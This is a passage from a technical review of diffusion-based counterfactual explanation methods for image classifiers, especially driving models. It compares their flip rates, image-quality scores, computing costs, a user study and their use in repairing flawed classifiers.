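The inversion in step 3 is close to exact, so denoising with the original prompt would give back nearly the same image. In principle, all differences should come from the changed token. To strengthen its effect, TIME exaggerates the difference between the two prompts. With *C_y* for the target prompt and *C_o* for the original one, the noise prediction is

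$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon(z_t,C_y)+w\,\big[\varepsilon(z_t,C_y)-\varepsilon(z_t,C_o)\big]$$

where *w* is the guidance weight. On smiling faces, pushing away from the original prompt in this way flipped 92.9% of decisions, while the usual form of guidance, which pushes away from an empty prompt, flipped 75.9%.

TIME uses very few model queries per image. It sorts the training images with one query each and reuses the tokens in every later search. Each attempt takes one more query to check the result. Hill climbing over pixels needed more than a thousand queries per photograph.

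The weakness of this approach is that each token comes from a whole group of images. The token for "move forward" describes what the images in that group have in common, including features the decision model doesn't use. If green lights usually appear with moving traffic, the token will contain both.

### Where trial and error survives

When the first attempt fails, several of these methods try again with more noise, stronger guidance or both. TIME's smile search starts with 25 of 50 noise steps and a guidance weight of 3. If that fails, it tries 30 steps with a weight of 4, then 35 steps with a weight of 4, and finally 35 steps with a weight of 6. DiME and MaskDiME keep the noise level fixed and raise the weight of the decision loss from 8 to 10 and then to 15.

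Unlike the attempts in a random search, each of these retries is a complete guided search, so there are only three or four. They also go from mild to strong settings, so an image whose prediction flips easily gets a small edit. But the only information a retry uses from earlier failures is that the image needs stronger settings.

Jeanneret and colleagues measured the effect of TIME's two settings on 1,000 portraits. Face similarity compares the encodings of the original and changed faces, with a maximum of 1.

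| Noise steps | Guidance weight | Flip rate | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 30.1% | 0.90 |
| 25 | 5 | 50.1% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 3 | 62.1% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 5 | 80.8% | 0.73 |
| 35 | 3 | 87.1% | 0.72 |
| 35 | 5 | 95.0% | 0.63 |

They advise users to raise the guidance weight before the number of steps, but the figures do not clearly support this order. At a similarity of about 0.82, more steps with a low weight flipped 62.1% of decisions, while fewer steps with a high weight flipped 50.1%. The same pattern appears at a similarity of about 0.73. However, extra steps take longer.

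Retries can also raise a method's flip rate, because an image counts as a success if any attempt flips it. A method that tries more settings has more chances to succeed, so readers can compare flip rates only if they know the number of attempts.

Repeating a search with new random noise can also produce several different explanations for one image. Guo and colleagues ran three methods five times on each face in a set. The average LPIPS distance between the results was 0.214 for DiME, 0.040 for MaskDiME and 0.017 for ACE. A high value is not necessarily an advantage, because much of DiME's variety comes from irrelevant changes, for example to the background. The low values for MaskDiME and ACE suggest that rerunning them will rarely reveal a second reason for a decision.

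### Results on road images

The table gives the published results for BDD100K, with STEEX as the pre-diffusion baseline. Lower is better for FID and sFID, and higher is better for S³ and COUT.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | S³ | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5% | 58.8 | – | – | – |
| DiME | 90.5% | 7.94 | 11.40 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| ACE, ℓ₁ distance | 99.9% | 1.02 | 6.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
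| ACE, ℓ₂ distance | 99.9% | 1.56 | 6.53 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| TIME | 81.8% | 51.5 | 76.18 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| MaskDiME | 100.0% | 3.19 | 7.85 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

ACE and MaskDiME are clearly ahead of the others. ACE has better FID and sFID, and MaskDiME has higher COUT. Their flip rates are too close to rank the two by.

Part of their lead in FID comes from copying pixels from the photograph. On 256-by-256 portraits, ACE's FID for smiles was 3.21 with the restoration step and 26.1 without it, while TIME, which redraws the whole picture, scored 10.98. sFID reduces this bias but does not remove it, since ACE's sFID also improved with restoration, from 36.8 to 20.2.

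COUT has a different bias, because it favors searches that continue after the decision has flipped. When Zeng and colleagues switched off early stopping in FiRe, COUT rose from 0.62 to 0.66, but FID worsened from 1.98 to 3.47 and the search changed more unrelated facial attributes. MaskDiME doesn't stop early within a run, so some of its advantage in COUT may come from stronger edits rather than better-chosen ones.

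The order is much the same on query images from the busier BDD-OIA. MaskDiME flipped 100% of decisions with an FID of 5.43, ACE with the ℓ₁ distance flipped 99.9% with an FID of 2.09, and DiME flipped 91.7% with an FID of 13.70.

### Why TIME changes most of the street

TIME did almost as well as the white-box methods on smiles, with a flip rate of 97.1%, but on road images it flipped the fewest decisions and changed the images the most. Jeanneret and colleagues report that it altered most parts of the image, which they expected because the decision to stop or drive on depends on several factors.

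The way TIME works suggests further reasons. Portraits sorted by smile differ mainly around the mouth, so the tokens mainly capture that difference. But streets sorted by "stop" and "move forward" differ in lights, traffic, distance to the car ahead and motion blur, so swapping the tokens changes all of these together. TIME also has no mask to protect the rest of the scene. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, in which each cell stands for 8 by 8 pixels. A distant traffic light covers little more than one cell, so it is difficult to change the light alone.

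The results can still give hints about the decision model. In one example, TIME removed the red lights and added motion blur to change "stop" to "move forward". In others, it placed objects in front of the car to change the decision to "stop". But when so much changes at once, a user cannot tell which change flipped the decision without testing each one separately.

Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that complex scenes, where large objects or several cues together affect the decision, "require specific architectures". They extend this criticism to their own method, ACE, whose small edits, such as recolouring a red light, are valid but too constrained to reveal much else about what the model has learned. They cite OCTET, which encodes each object separately, as an example of a more suitable design.

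MaskDiME's later results weaken this conclusion in one respect. The method has no special treatment of road scenes, yet it flipped every decision while staying close to the photograph, so flipping the decision with a small, realistic edit does not require a special architecture. The criticism of narrow edits still applies, because none of the scores in the table measures whether a method found that the distance to the car ahead mattered. MaskDiME's masks also favour the same kind of local change as ACE.

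### Newer methods and road scenes

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CECAS, which, like MaskDiME, was tested on road scenes, using the BDD-OIA dataset. CECAS extends ACE by penalizing changes to "spurious" factors, which correlate with a label but don't cause it. An additional network splits the decision model's internal features into causal and spurious ones, and the search then tries to flip the decision while leaving the spurious ones unchanged.

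CECAS flipped 99.5% of the road decisions with an FID of 15.3, while ACE flipped 99.9% with an FID of 9.5. CECAS had the higher COUT, at 0.77 against 0.73. Qiao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to grade the images from 1 to 10. CECAS scored higher than ACE on seven of eight datasets, but lower on BDD-OIA, at 7.77 against 7.86. The causal penalty brought no clear benefit on road scenes, perhaps because its weight there was only 0.005, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 on the smaller face images.

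A stronger penalty could make the method less useful for inspecting a driving model. On faces, raising the penalty's weight lowered the flip rate, which Qiao and colleagues take as a sign that many of the easier flips relied on spurious shortcuts. They want to avoid such flips because a person can't get meaningful advice from them. But someone inspecting a driving model needs to find those shortcuts, and a search that holds spurious factors fixed would tend to hide them.

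The CECAS experiments also show that scores are safest to compare within a single paper, because the same method can score very differently in another. DiME flipped 60.5% of BDD-OIA decisions in the CECAS experiments but 91.7% in the ACE paper, and ACE's sFID was 91.7 in the CECAS experiments but about 22 in the ACE paper. Different settings or image samples could explain these gaps, since FID depends strongly on the number of images.

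Concept-based methods have fewer results on road scenes so far. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", into the diffusion model. A user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the relevant region. They report results only for faces. A road version would need training images labelled with concepts such as "green light" or "pedestrian on the crossing", and it could vary only the labelled concepts.

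Their method also tends not to produce combinations that are rare in its training data. When used to add beards to women's faces, it produced a beard in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for an older diffusion method. Oueslati and colleagues present this as faithfulness to the data. For a driving model it could be a drawback, because rare scenes, such as a green light above a stationary queue, help to separate the effects of two cues.

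## What each search costs

Some searches finish an image in under a second but first need days of training. Others need no training but take minutes per image. The total cost of explaining *N* images is

$$C = C_{\text{train}} + N\times(S\times c)\times A$$

Here *C*<sub>train</sub> is the one-off cost of training, *S* is the number of steps in one search and *c* is the cost of a step. *A* is the average number of attempts per image, which is 1 if no search needs a retry. Costs can be in seconds, model queries or money, as long as they all use the same unit.

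The number of attempts is easy to overlook. For TIME, Jeanneret and colleagues estimate 45 seconds per portrait, based on one attempt with 35 noise steps. But TIME starts with 25 steps and retries up to three times with stronger settings. In separate tests, the first three settings flipped 30.1%, 74.0% and 92.9% of decisions. Suppose that time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and that a portrait which flips at one setting also flips at every stronger one. Every portrait then takes the first attempt, 69.9% take a second, 26.0% a third and 7.1% a fourth, so the average time is

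$$32+0.699\times 39+0.260\times 45+0.071\times 45\approx 74\ \text{seconds}$$

This is about two attempts per portrait, and a portrait that needs all four takes 161 seconds. Jeanneret and colleagues measured 62 seconds for ACE, so retries could change which of the two methods is faster.

Failures raise the cost further. On road images TIME flips 81.8% of decisions, so 1,000 counterfactual examples require about 1,220 query images.

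### The cost of one attempt

The table shows how much computation one attempt on one image takes. An asterisk marks a figure that a paper reports. The others follow from step counts or from earlier assumptions, such as 1,000 queries a second and five seconds per image edit. "Small face" means 128 by 128 pixels.

| Search | Model queries | Gradient passes | Generator passes | One-off training | Time per image | Access needed |
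|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel changes, heavy noise | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 s | decisions |
| Hill climbing over pixels | 1,665* to 7,899* | 0 | 0 | none | 2 to 8 s | probabilities |
| Gradient descent on pixels | 1 | 100 | 0 | none | under 1 s | weights |
| Object removal, 12 objects and all pairs | 78 | 0 | 78 image edits | none with a ready-made editor | 6.5 min | decisions |
| Simulator, up to two of five settings | 101 | 0 | 101 simulator runs | none, but someone must build the scene | 101 min with one-minute drives | decisions |
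| STEEX | 1 | 100 | 101 | days* | – | weights |
| OCTET | 1 | one per step | one per step | 17 days for the generator* | 28 s*, road image | weights |
| SAFE | 1 | 1 | 1 | one generator per decision model | – | weights |
| DiME | 1 | 60 | 1,830 | days* | 44 s*, small face | weights |
| ACE | 1 | 50 | 255 | days* | 8 s*, small face | weights |
| MaskDiME | 1 | 60 | 60 to 120 | none if DiME's diffusion model exists* | 1 to 1.5 s, small face | weights |
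| FiRe | up to 15 | up to 315 | up to 15 | 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four GPUs* | 0.4 s*, small face | weights |
| TIME | 1 | 0 | 280 | hours*, plus one query per training image | 45 s*, 256-by-256 portrait | decisions |
| DiDAE | 1 | 0 | one inversion, one decoding | one decoder per image domain* | 0.02 to 2.9 s* | outputs |

DiDAE is the method from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which changes an image's code in one calculated step.

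Some of these counts are higher than the descriptions of the methods suggest. TIME uses 35 noise steps but makes 280 generator passes, because it runs the steps once in each direction, on two linked copies of the image, and with two prompts. FiRe runs at most 15 rounds, but each round takes 20 gradient passes on slightly altered copies of the image to find the region to edit, and one more to edit it. MaskDiME's count depends on whether the program uses the same network run for the denoising step and the clean estimate.

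A generator pass also costs more in ACE than in DiME, because ACE runs its generator backwards as well as forwards.

### Measured times and memory

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) introduced FastDiME in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* and timed it against older methods. They changed the smile classification of 1,000 small face images, five at a time, on an RTX 5000 graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

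| Method | Time for 1,000 faces | GPU memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 12 h 10 min | 1,600 |
| ACE, ℓ₁ distance | 2 h 18 min | 13,100 |
| FastDiME | 46 min | 1,600 |
| FastDiME without its mask | 36 min | 1,600 |

FastDiME was 16 times as fast as DiME. The speed-up of "up to 20 times" in the paper's conclusion matches that of the version without the mask.

DiME's time per batch varied by about a third around its average, probably because of its retries, while ACE's varied by less than 2%.

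ACE uses eight times as much memory as DiME, probably because its exact gradient requires the intermediate results of every denoising step. Weng and colleagues could fit at most ten faces on the graphics card at once. A road image has as many pixels as eight of these faces, so the same card might hold only one at a time.

Guo and colleagues repeated the test on a 32 GB V100 card. MaskDiME was more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, and it used about a tenth of ACE's memory. They attribute part of the gain to fewer retries, because MaskDiME's stronger guidance more often succeeds at the first setting.

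FiRe is faster still, taking 6.37 minutes for 1,000 small faces, which Zeng and colleagues report is about a third of MaskDiME's time on the same hardware. The run used 1.28 petaFLOPs (1.28 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations), about an eighth of MaskDiME's count. Running time does not fall in proportion to the amount of arithmetic. In Jeanneret and colleagues' measurements, TIME needed about a tenth of DiME's operations (98 trillion against 1,004 trillion per portrait) but was only 3.6 times as fast.

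FiRe is faster per face, but its network had to be trained first. Zeng and colleagues trained it for 20.4 hours on four GPUs for the small faces, while MaskDiME reused a published diffusion model. FiRe saves about 12.7 minutes per 1,000 faces, so it makes up its training time only after about 96,000 faces. If no suitable diffusion model existed, MaskDiME would need training too, and FiRe would be ahead much sooner.

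DiDAE reached the highest speed of any method that reliably flips decisions. On one A100, a data-centre GPU, it produced 47.8 counterfactual examples a second, while DiME, ACE and a third gradient-based method, SCE, produced 0.02 to 0.03. But these speeds were measured on Square, a synthetic dataset of images that each show a square on a plain background. DiDAE slowed to 14.3 a second on face photographs and 0.35 on microscope images of tissue, where FastDiME was slightly faster at 0.43. There is no result for road scenes.

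The same comparison includes an older diffusion autoencoder that was even faster on Square, at 57.1 images a second, but it did not flip any decisions.

### A budget for road images

OCTET has a published time for road images. Zemni and colleagues report about 28 seconds per image when the GPU processes 16 at once. Inversion takes 85% of this time, or 23.8 seconds, and the search itself takes 4.2 seconds. For 1,000 images the total is

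$$1{,}000\times 28\ \text{s}=28{,}000\ \text{s}\approx 7.8\ \text{hours}$$

Before that, they trained the generator for 17 days on one A100. This equals the search time for about 52,000 images:

$$\frac{17\times 86{,}400\ \text{s}}{28\ \text{s}}\approx 52{,}000$$

With 1,000 images, generator training therefore accounts for 98% of the combined time. The encoder adds two rounds of 150,000 training steps.

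A team can train the generator once and reuse it for several decision models, because its training does not involve the decision model. But the second round of encoder training and the inversion use the decision model's features, so a team has to repeat both for each new model.

For a single model, several searches can reuse one inversion. Explaining all four driving actions for one photograph would take 23.8 + 4 × 4.2 = 40.6 seconds with a shared inversion, instead of 112 seconds for four separate runs. Reusing the inversion saves the same amount of time when a user tries several values of λ.

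The timings above for DiME, ACE and MaskDiME are for small faces, so a road budget has to scale them up. If time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a road image takes eight times as long as a small face. DiME also uses fewer noise steps on roads, which cuts its generator passes from 1,830 to 1,035. For the 2,259 validation images in BDD-OIA, this gives:

| Method | Time per road image | Whole validation set |
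|---|---|---|
| MaskDiME | about 12 s (estimate) | 7.5 hours |
| OCTET | 28 s (measured) | 17.6 hours |
| ACE | about 66 s (estimate) | 41 hours |
| DiME | about 200 s (estimate) | 5.2 days |

The three estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the diffusion networks for roads and faces differ in size and the timings come from different GPUs.

### One image, a validation set, or paid queries

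For a single image, such as a photograph from one incident, training a generator makes little sense. Removing objects with a ready-made image editor takes a few minutes and works with any decision model. If the user has the model's weights and a suitable diffusion model already exists, MaskDiME is faster. OCTET's 28 seconds per image is an average over a batch of 16, which takes about seven and a half minutes. Even with a trained generator, a single image on its own would take somewhere between those two times.

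For a whole validation set, the time per image matters more, and training is easier to justify. But people also have to look at the results, and at one minute per example, 2,259 examples take almost 38 hours, longer than the search with OCTET or MaskDiME. A faster search would then save little time overall, unless a program processes the examples or people can judge them in groups.

DiDAE allows such grouping because each of its edits follows a named or numbered direction in the code. A person can therefore label all the examples for a direction at once by looking at one collage. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* tests this for retraining classifiers that rely on a misleading cue. On Square, one label per direction worked as well as an automatic judgement of every example. On face photographs, labelling by direction lost about a third of the improvement,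 because a single direction often mixed useful and useless examples.

A model that is reachable only through paid queries rules out every method that needs its weights. Suppose each query costs one cent and the user wants to explain 1,000 road images:

- Hill climbing over pixels, at 1,665 queries per image, costs about $16,700 and mostly finds adversarial perturbations.
- Testing 12 objects and all their pairs, at 78 queries per image, costs $780.
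- TIME first needs a decision for every training image. With the roughly 16,000 training images in BDD-OIA and two attempts per query image, it costs about $180.

TIME uses fewer queries than object removal when there are more than about 210 images. If the model's owner already has a log of its decisions on suitable images, TIME needs no initial queries and uses fewer from the first image. However, TIME changes most of the street at once, so it is harder to tell which object mattered than with object removal.

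### Why published speeds do not form a ranking

Three papers timed both ACE and DiME, with different results. ACE was 5.3 times as fast as DiME in Weng and colleagues' test, 2.6 times as fast in Jeanneret and colleagues' test, and at most about 1.5 times as fast in the DiDAE comparison. Weng and colleagues used small face images on an RTX 5000, while Jeanneret and colleagues used 256-by-256 portraits on a GTX 1080, an older gaming card.

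The absolute times are just as inconsistent. ACE took about 8 seconds per face on the RTX 5000, but about 33 seconds per image on the much more powerful A100. Image size, the number of steps and the number of images processed together can easily affect the time more than the choice of GPU does.

Papers also time different parts of the process. Zeng and colleagues leave out the time spent loading and saving images. Zhang and colleagues point out that work on patch swapping has often reported edits per second. Because one explanation takes several edits, they also record how much each edit raises the probability of the target class.

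Failed attempts distort comparisons most. One example is the diffusion autoencoder that flipped nothing. On Square, ACE produced 0.03 images a second, but only 1.2% of its attempts passed a strict test for flips, which requires the change to work on other classifiers too. It therefore produced one such flip every 46 minutes. SCE was slightly slower, at 0.02 images a second, but 92.1% of its attempts passed, so it produced one every 54 seconds.

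### Counting under a fixed budget

A fairer comparison gives every search a fixed budget and counts everything it uses. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) does this for decisions based on tables of data, such as loan applications. Its new method, ReCo-MCTS, uses a large language model to propose changes and the decision model's responses to choose which candidates to develop further. It is allowed 30 language model calls per input. Three older methods, including DiCE's random sampler and Growing Spheres, are instead allowed 150, 1,000 or 10,000 model queries.

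Tabei counts each candidate in a batch as a separate query and includes the queries a method uses to tidy up its results. Inputs for which a method finds nothing count as zeros in the average.

DiCE returned no examples with 150 or 1,000 queries because its sampler needs at least 2,000. Counting each batch as one query would have hidden this. Growing Spheres found examples for only 12 of 400 inputs even with 10,000 queries, although Tabei had to adapt it to categorical features and strict rules about permitted changes.

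With its largest budget, DiCE compares with ReCo-MCTS as follows:

| Average per input | ReCo-MCTS | DiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct counterfactual examples | 75.2 | 21.0 |
| Model queries | 126.6 | 10,000 |
| Language model calls | 30 | 0 |
| Time | 232 s | 1.03 s |

Tabei states that these amounts of computing are not equal and does not name an overall winner. DiCE's examples also changed fewer features on every dataset.

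Which search is faster depends on how long each query takes. The decision models in this test were so fast that DiCE's 10,000 queries took about a second. If every query took an extra 23 milliseconds and the queries ran one after another, DiCE and ReCo-MCTS would take equally long. With an even slower decision model, ReCo-MCTS would finish first.

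## What the examples found reveal about a driving model

When a search changes the model's decision from "stop" to "move forward", it shows that something in the difference between two similar images was enough to flip the decision in that scene. The same change might have no effect in other scenes, and other changes might have worked equally well in this one, so a user needs more evidence to learn what the model relies on in general.

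### Two weaknesses that STEEX exposed

Jacob and colleagues examined the "move forward" classifier with searches that could each change only one class of object. Recolouring traffic lights and brake lights often flipped its decision, as one would hope, but two other results were worrying.

One finding came from the scene at the start of the report, where a green light alone was enough for the model to predict "move forward" even though a stopped car still blocked the way. Jacob and colleagues describe this as a potentially safety-critical problem. The training labels may have contributed to it, because a clip in which the light has just turned green could be labeled "move forward" while the car ahead has barely begun to move.

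The other result came from searches that could change only buildings. Adding green gleams to a facade could change the decision to "move forward", and adding red ones could change it to "stop". The model apparently responds to patches of red and green light even where there is no traffic light. ACE later tested the same classifier with a different kind of generator, and it also added traffic-light colours to buildings, although its search was not directed at them. The gleams are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of STEEX's generator.

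Jacob and colleagues show individual examples and do not report how often changing a building flips the decision. A search restricted to buildings can only change buildings, even if flipping the decision takes a large change. The sizes of the changes also don't show whether buildings matter more than traffic lights, because the codes for different classes have different scales.

Jacob and colleagues also checked whether STEEX's examples reflect the model under study. They trained three classifiers to judge whether a face is young, one using only the top of the image, one the middle and one the bottom. STEEX changed hats and hair more for the first classifier than for the other two, noses and glasses more for the second, and necks and necklaces more for the third. The examples thus reflected known differences between the models, though these differences are much coarser than a sensitivity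 to gleams on a wall.

### One scene, many valid answers

Jacob and colleagues expected a driving decision to have many valid counterfactual examples. Even if a search could list them all, the user would still have to work out which were relevant. STEEX keeps the layout fixed partly to shorten this list.

Zemni and colleagues used OCTET to produce three counterfactual examples for a single photograph in which the model predicted that a left turn was possible. An unrestricted search moved the cars parked on the left closer. A search restricted to a yellow car moved that car to the left, and a search restricted to the road added a double line. Each change reversed the model's decision. A user who saw only one of these images could conclude that the model responds to parked cars, to one particular car, or to lane markings, depending on the image.

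What a search finds depends as much on the kind of change it allows as on the object it changes. Both the distance to the car ahead and that car's brake lights affect the model's "move forward" and "stop" decisions. The full version of OCTET changed the distance, while the version that could change only appearance changed the brake lights.

A counterfactual example is therefore evidence that a cue matters, but not that other cues don't. Running several searches with different restrictions gives a more complete view of which cues matter and can produce unexpected results. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the model did not classify stopping as possible. OCTET changed this prediction by adding another vehicle with lit brake lights. Zemni and colleagues thought this result was surprising enough to investigate further.

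### OCTET's user study

Zemni and colleagues also tested whether such examples help people understand a model. They trained a classifier to decide whether a car can turn right and deliberately gave it a flaw, so that cars on the left affected its decisions as well as obstacles on the right.

The study had 40 volunteers, whom the researchers divided at random into two groups of 20. Each person filled in an online form with two parts:

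1. In the observation phase, both groups saw 16 road images and the model's decision on each. One group also saw OCTET's counterfactual example for each image.
2. In the questionnaire phase, both groups saw 12 new images without explanations and guessed the model's decisions.

The people given counterfactual examples guessed 70% of the decisions correctly (about 8.4 out of 12), compared with 52.5% (6.3 out of 12) for the control group. An unpaired t-test gave *p* = 0.0028, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the examples had no effect.

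The control group's score is close to what random guessing would give. Zemni and colleagues chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half of them, with equal numbers of each kind of correct and incorrect decision. Someone who judged every road perfectly but knew nothing about the model would have scored 50%. To score higher, participants had to learn how the model behaved, including its mistakes.

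At the end, the form asked people to describe in their own words what had influenced their last prediction and whether they had noticed any particular or unexpected behaviour in the model. Zemni and colleagues counted how many people used the word "left". In the group with counterfactual examples, 13 of 20 people (65%) did, compared with nobody in the control group. One person in the control group wrote instead that yellow lines meant the car could not turn right, and another thought the model ignored yellow lines.

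This is the most direct evidence that counterfactual examples can help people find a flaw in a driving model, but the study was small. With 20 people, an observed rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 82%. The volunteers were also familiar with deep learning, so a road-safety inspector or a passenger might do worse. The questions prompted them to look for a problem. The word count is also a crude measure, since it would miss someone who wrote that the model reacts to cars "on both sides".

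The study tested only one model with one flaw, and OCTET was well suited to finding that flaw because it can add and move cars. Sensitivity to the writing on billboards would have been a much harder test.

The study also had no group that saw a different kind of explanation. The people with counterfactual examples saw 32 images with known decisions, twice as many as the control group, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra images. A second control group with 32 ordinary photographs could have tested this. Such a control matters because *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* cites user studies in which the nearest training examples helped people judge a model's decisions at least as well as saliency maps did.

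Seven of the 20 people who saw counterfactual examples did not mention the flaw. Earlier work often measured bias detection automatically, by checking with a second network whether the biased feature changed in the counterfactual images. Zemni and colleagues point out that a feature can change in an image without a person noticing the change or understanding why it matters.

### What FID and flip rate leave out

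FID rewards a search for leaving pixels untouched, a bias that Jeanneret and colleagues designed sFID to reduce. On BDD-OIA, the two scores give very different impressions:

| Method | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, ℓ₁ distance | 2.09 | 22.13 |
| DiME | 13.70 | 26.06 |

By FID, DiME's images are more than six times as far from real photographs as ACE's, but by sFID the difference is only 18%. Some of the increase from FID to sFID does not come from the searches, because even two sets of untouched photographs have a distance above zero. The ranking can also depend on the score. On 256-by-256 portraits with age as the decision, ACE with the ℓ₂ distance had a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse sFID (28.2 against 27.8).

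Neither score measures whether a change explains anything. An invisible adversarial perturbation would probably do well on flip rate, FID and closeness to the query image. A better test is to use the examples for a task that succeeds only if they are informative.

### Correcting a flawed model

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested searches by using their results to repair classifiers with a known flaw. In one experiment, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the corner of face portraits so that it often appeared together with a smile. A classifier trained on these images learned to use the tag as well as the mouth. The repair works as follows:

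1. A search produces counterfactual examples for the flawed classifier.
2. A teacher judges whether each example changed the feature that should matter, here the smile, or only something irrelevant, such as the tag.
3. If only something irrelevant changed, the example goes into the training set with the label of the original image.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

A portrait that flipped from "smiling" to "not smiling" because the tag disappeared thus returns to the training set with the label "smiling". For the teacher, Bender and colleagues used a program with access to the right answers. They measured success on test images in which the tag no longer went together with smiling:

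$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{1-\text{accuracy before}}$$

If the repair raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, for instance, it removes half of the errors, so the gain is 50%. A negative gain means the repair made the classifier worse.

The table shows the results for the classifier that used the tag. The third column gives the share of flips that also worked on a second network. Bender and colleagues trained this network from different starting weights to imitate the classifier. An adversarial perturbation tailored to one set of weights usually doesn't work on the second network.

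| Search | Flip rate | Flips that also worked on the second network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped more than twice as many decisions as ACE, but its examples barely helped with the repair. On microscope images of tissue, DiME flipped 93% of decisions, but its gain was −3.8%.

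SCE, the "smooth counterfactual explorer", is Bender and colleagues' own method. It follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier, which helps it avoid small local irregularities. SCE checks every flip on the original classifier, which addresses the objection to explaining a robust substitute. At each step it restores parts of the image that don't need to change, and it prevents a second example from repeating the change in the first.

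That last rule partly addresses the problem of many answers. For a classifier that recognises blond hair, SCE produced one example with darker hair and another with different male or female features, which showed that the classifier also used sex as a cue. But variety contributed less to the repair. On the synthetic Square dataset, removing the rule lowered the gain only from 93.4% to 89.9%, while removing the diffusion model that keeps the images realistic lowered it to 32.8%.

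*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, from October 2026, repeated the repair test with DiDAE, which edits one feature direction at a time. DiDAE gained more than SCE on blond hair (35.5% against 23.4%) and tissue images (35.0% against 22.2%), though the tissue result varied widely between runs. SCE was ahead on Square (90.6% against 77.0%).

The blond-hair result shows that even the check on a second network can mislead. SCE passed a strict flip test on 96.5% of attempts and DiDAE on 58.9%, yet DiDAE's examples were more useful. SCE often added masks and textures to faces, and the same meaningless pattern can sometimes fool several related networks. Such patterns cannot teach the classifier much, so the 2026 paper gives the gain more weight than the other scores.

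Gain also depends on how researchers run the test. DiME's gain on Square was 9.3% in the 2025 paper and 69.1% in the 2026 one. Gains, like FID scores, are therefore comparable only within the same experiment.

Neither paper tested a driving model, but the procedure would work with both of STEEX's discoveries. A photograph with a red traffic light and a green gleam on a facade would go back into the training set with the label "stop", as would the scene with a green light and a stopped car in the way. But judging a street scene is harder for the teacher than spotting a copyright tag, because the right decision can depend on several objects together.

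### From single examples to general statements

To move from one example to a general claim, a user must form a hypothesis and test it on other images. Jeanneret and colleagues did this by hand with ACE. Many of ACE's examples for changing "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed a person with and without one. The frown changed the classifier's answer. They also found that high cheekbones could make the classifier detect a smile on someone who wasn't smiling, and that red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. These tests were on individuals, but they used real photographs, so the generator could not have caused these effects.

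*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) turns this process into a general framework. It starts with counterfactual examples for individual images. Language models, including some that can read images, then translate the changes into general statements about the classifier. Finally, GIFT edits images to match each statement and measures the effect on the classifier's decisions.

A simple way to measure such an effect is to average the change in the decision over *N* images:

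$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[D(x_i')-D(x_i)\big]$$

Here *x_i′* is the edited version of image *x_i*, and *D* is 1 for "move forward" and 0 for "stop". Suppose the hypothesis is that green gleams on buildings cause "move forward". In an invented example, adding a gleam to 200 "stop" photographs flips 30 decisions, so the effect is 0.15. If adding a grey patch of the same size flips 4, the effect of editing a building at all is 0.02, and about 0.13 is attributable to the green light. A measurement like this would give the rate missing from the STEEX result.

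Verification can reject false hypotheses, but it only tests those that the language models suggest. If a search never changes billboards, the language models have no example from which to infer that billboards matter. Editing errors can also distort the result, as they do when a search removes objects.

Many other text explanations lack this check. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) criticises methods that choose descriptions by their similarity to the image, without measuring their effect on the classifier. Its method, FaithTrace, uses the classifier's feature space to estimate how strongly a described concept influences the prediction. This needs no edited image, but the estimated effect may not appear in a real picture.

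The DiDAE experiments show how large that gap can be. DiDAE can rank thousands of feature directions by how often they flip a classifier's decision. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, calculations in feature space predicted 309 flips for a direction automatically named "hertfordshire". When DiDAE generated the images and ran the real classifier on them, only 4 of those flips occurred with the intended feature also moving the right way. A direction for water jets, a shortcut that the researchers had planted, kept 92 of its 444 predicted flips and ranked first.

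The same ranking revealed a new shortcut in a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The classifier relied partly on a view along railway tracks and could label an empty track as a freight car. One round of repair raised its average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. But many of the track images changed the whole scene instead of only adding rails, and it is not clear how well the method would isolate a cue in a crowded street.

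### Counterfactual reasoning in words

Vision-language driving models can write about what would have happened in a different situation, so a user could, in principle, ask one whether it would still stop without the pedestrian instead of searching for a counterfactual example. But the answer is another output of the model and may not match what it would do if the pedestrian were gone.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, studied how this kind of reasoning affects driving decisions. They trained five open models on videos of accidents and normal driving. One version of each model described the scene and then chose to stop, slow down or keep its speed. The other version first wrote about the cause of the accident and what would have happened without it.

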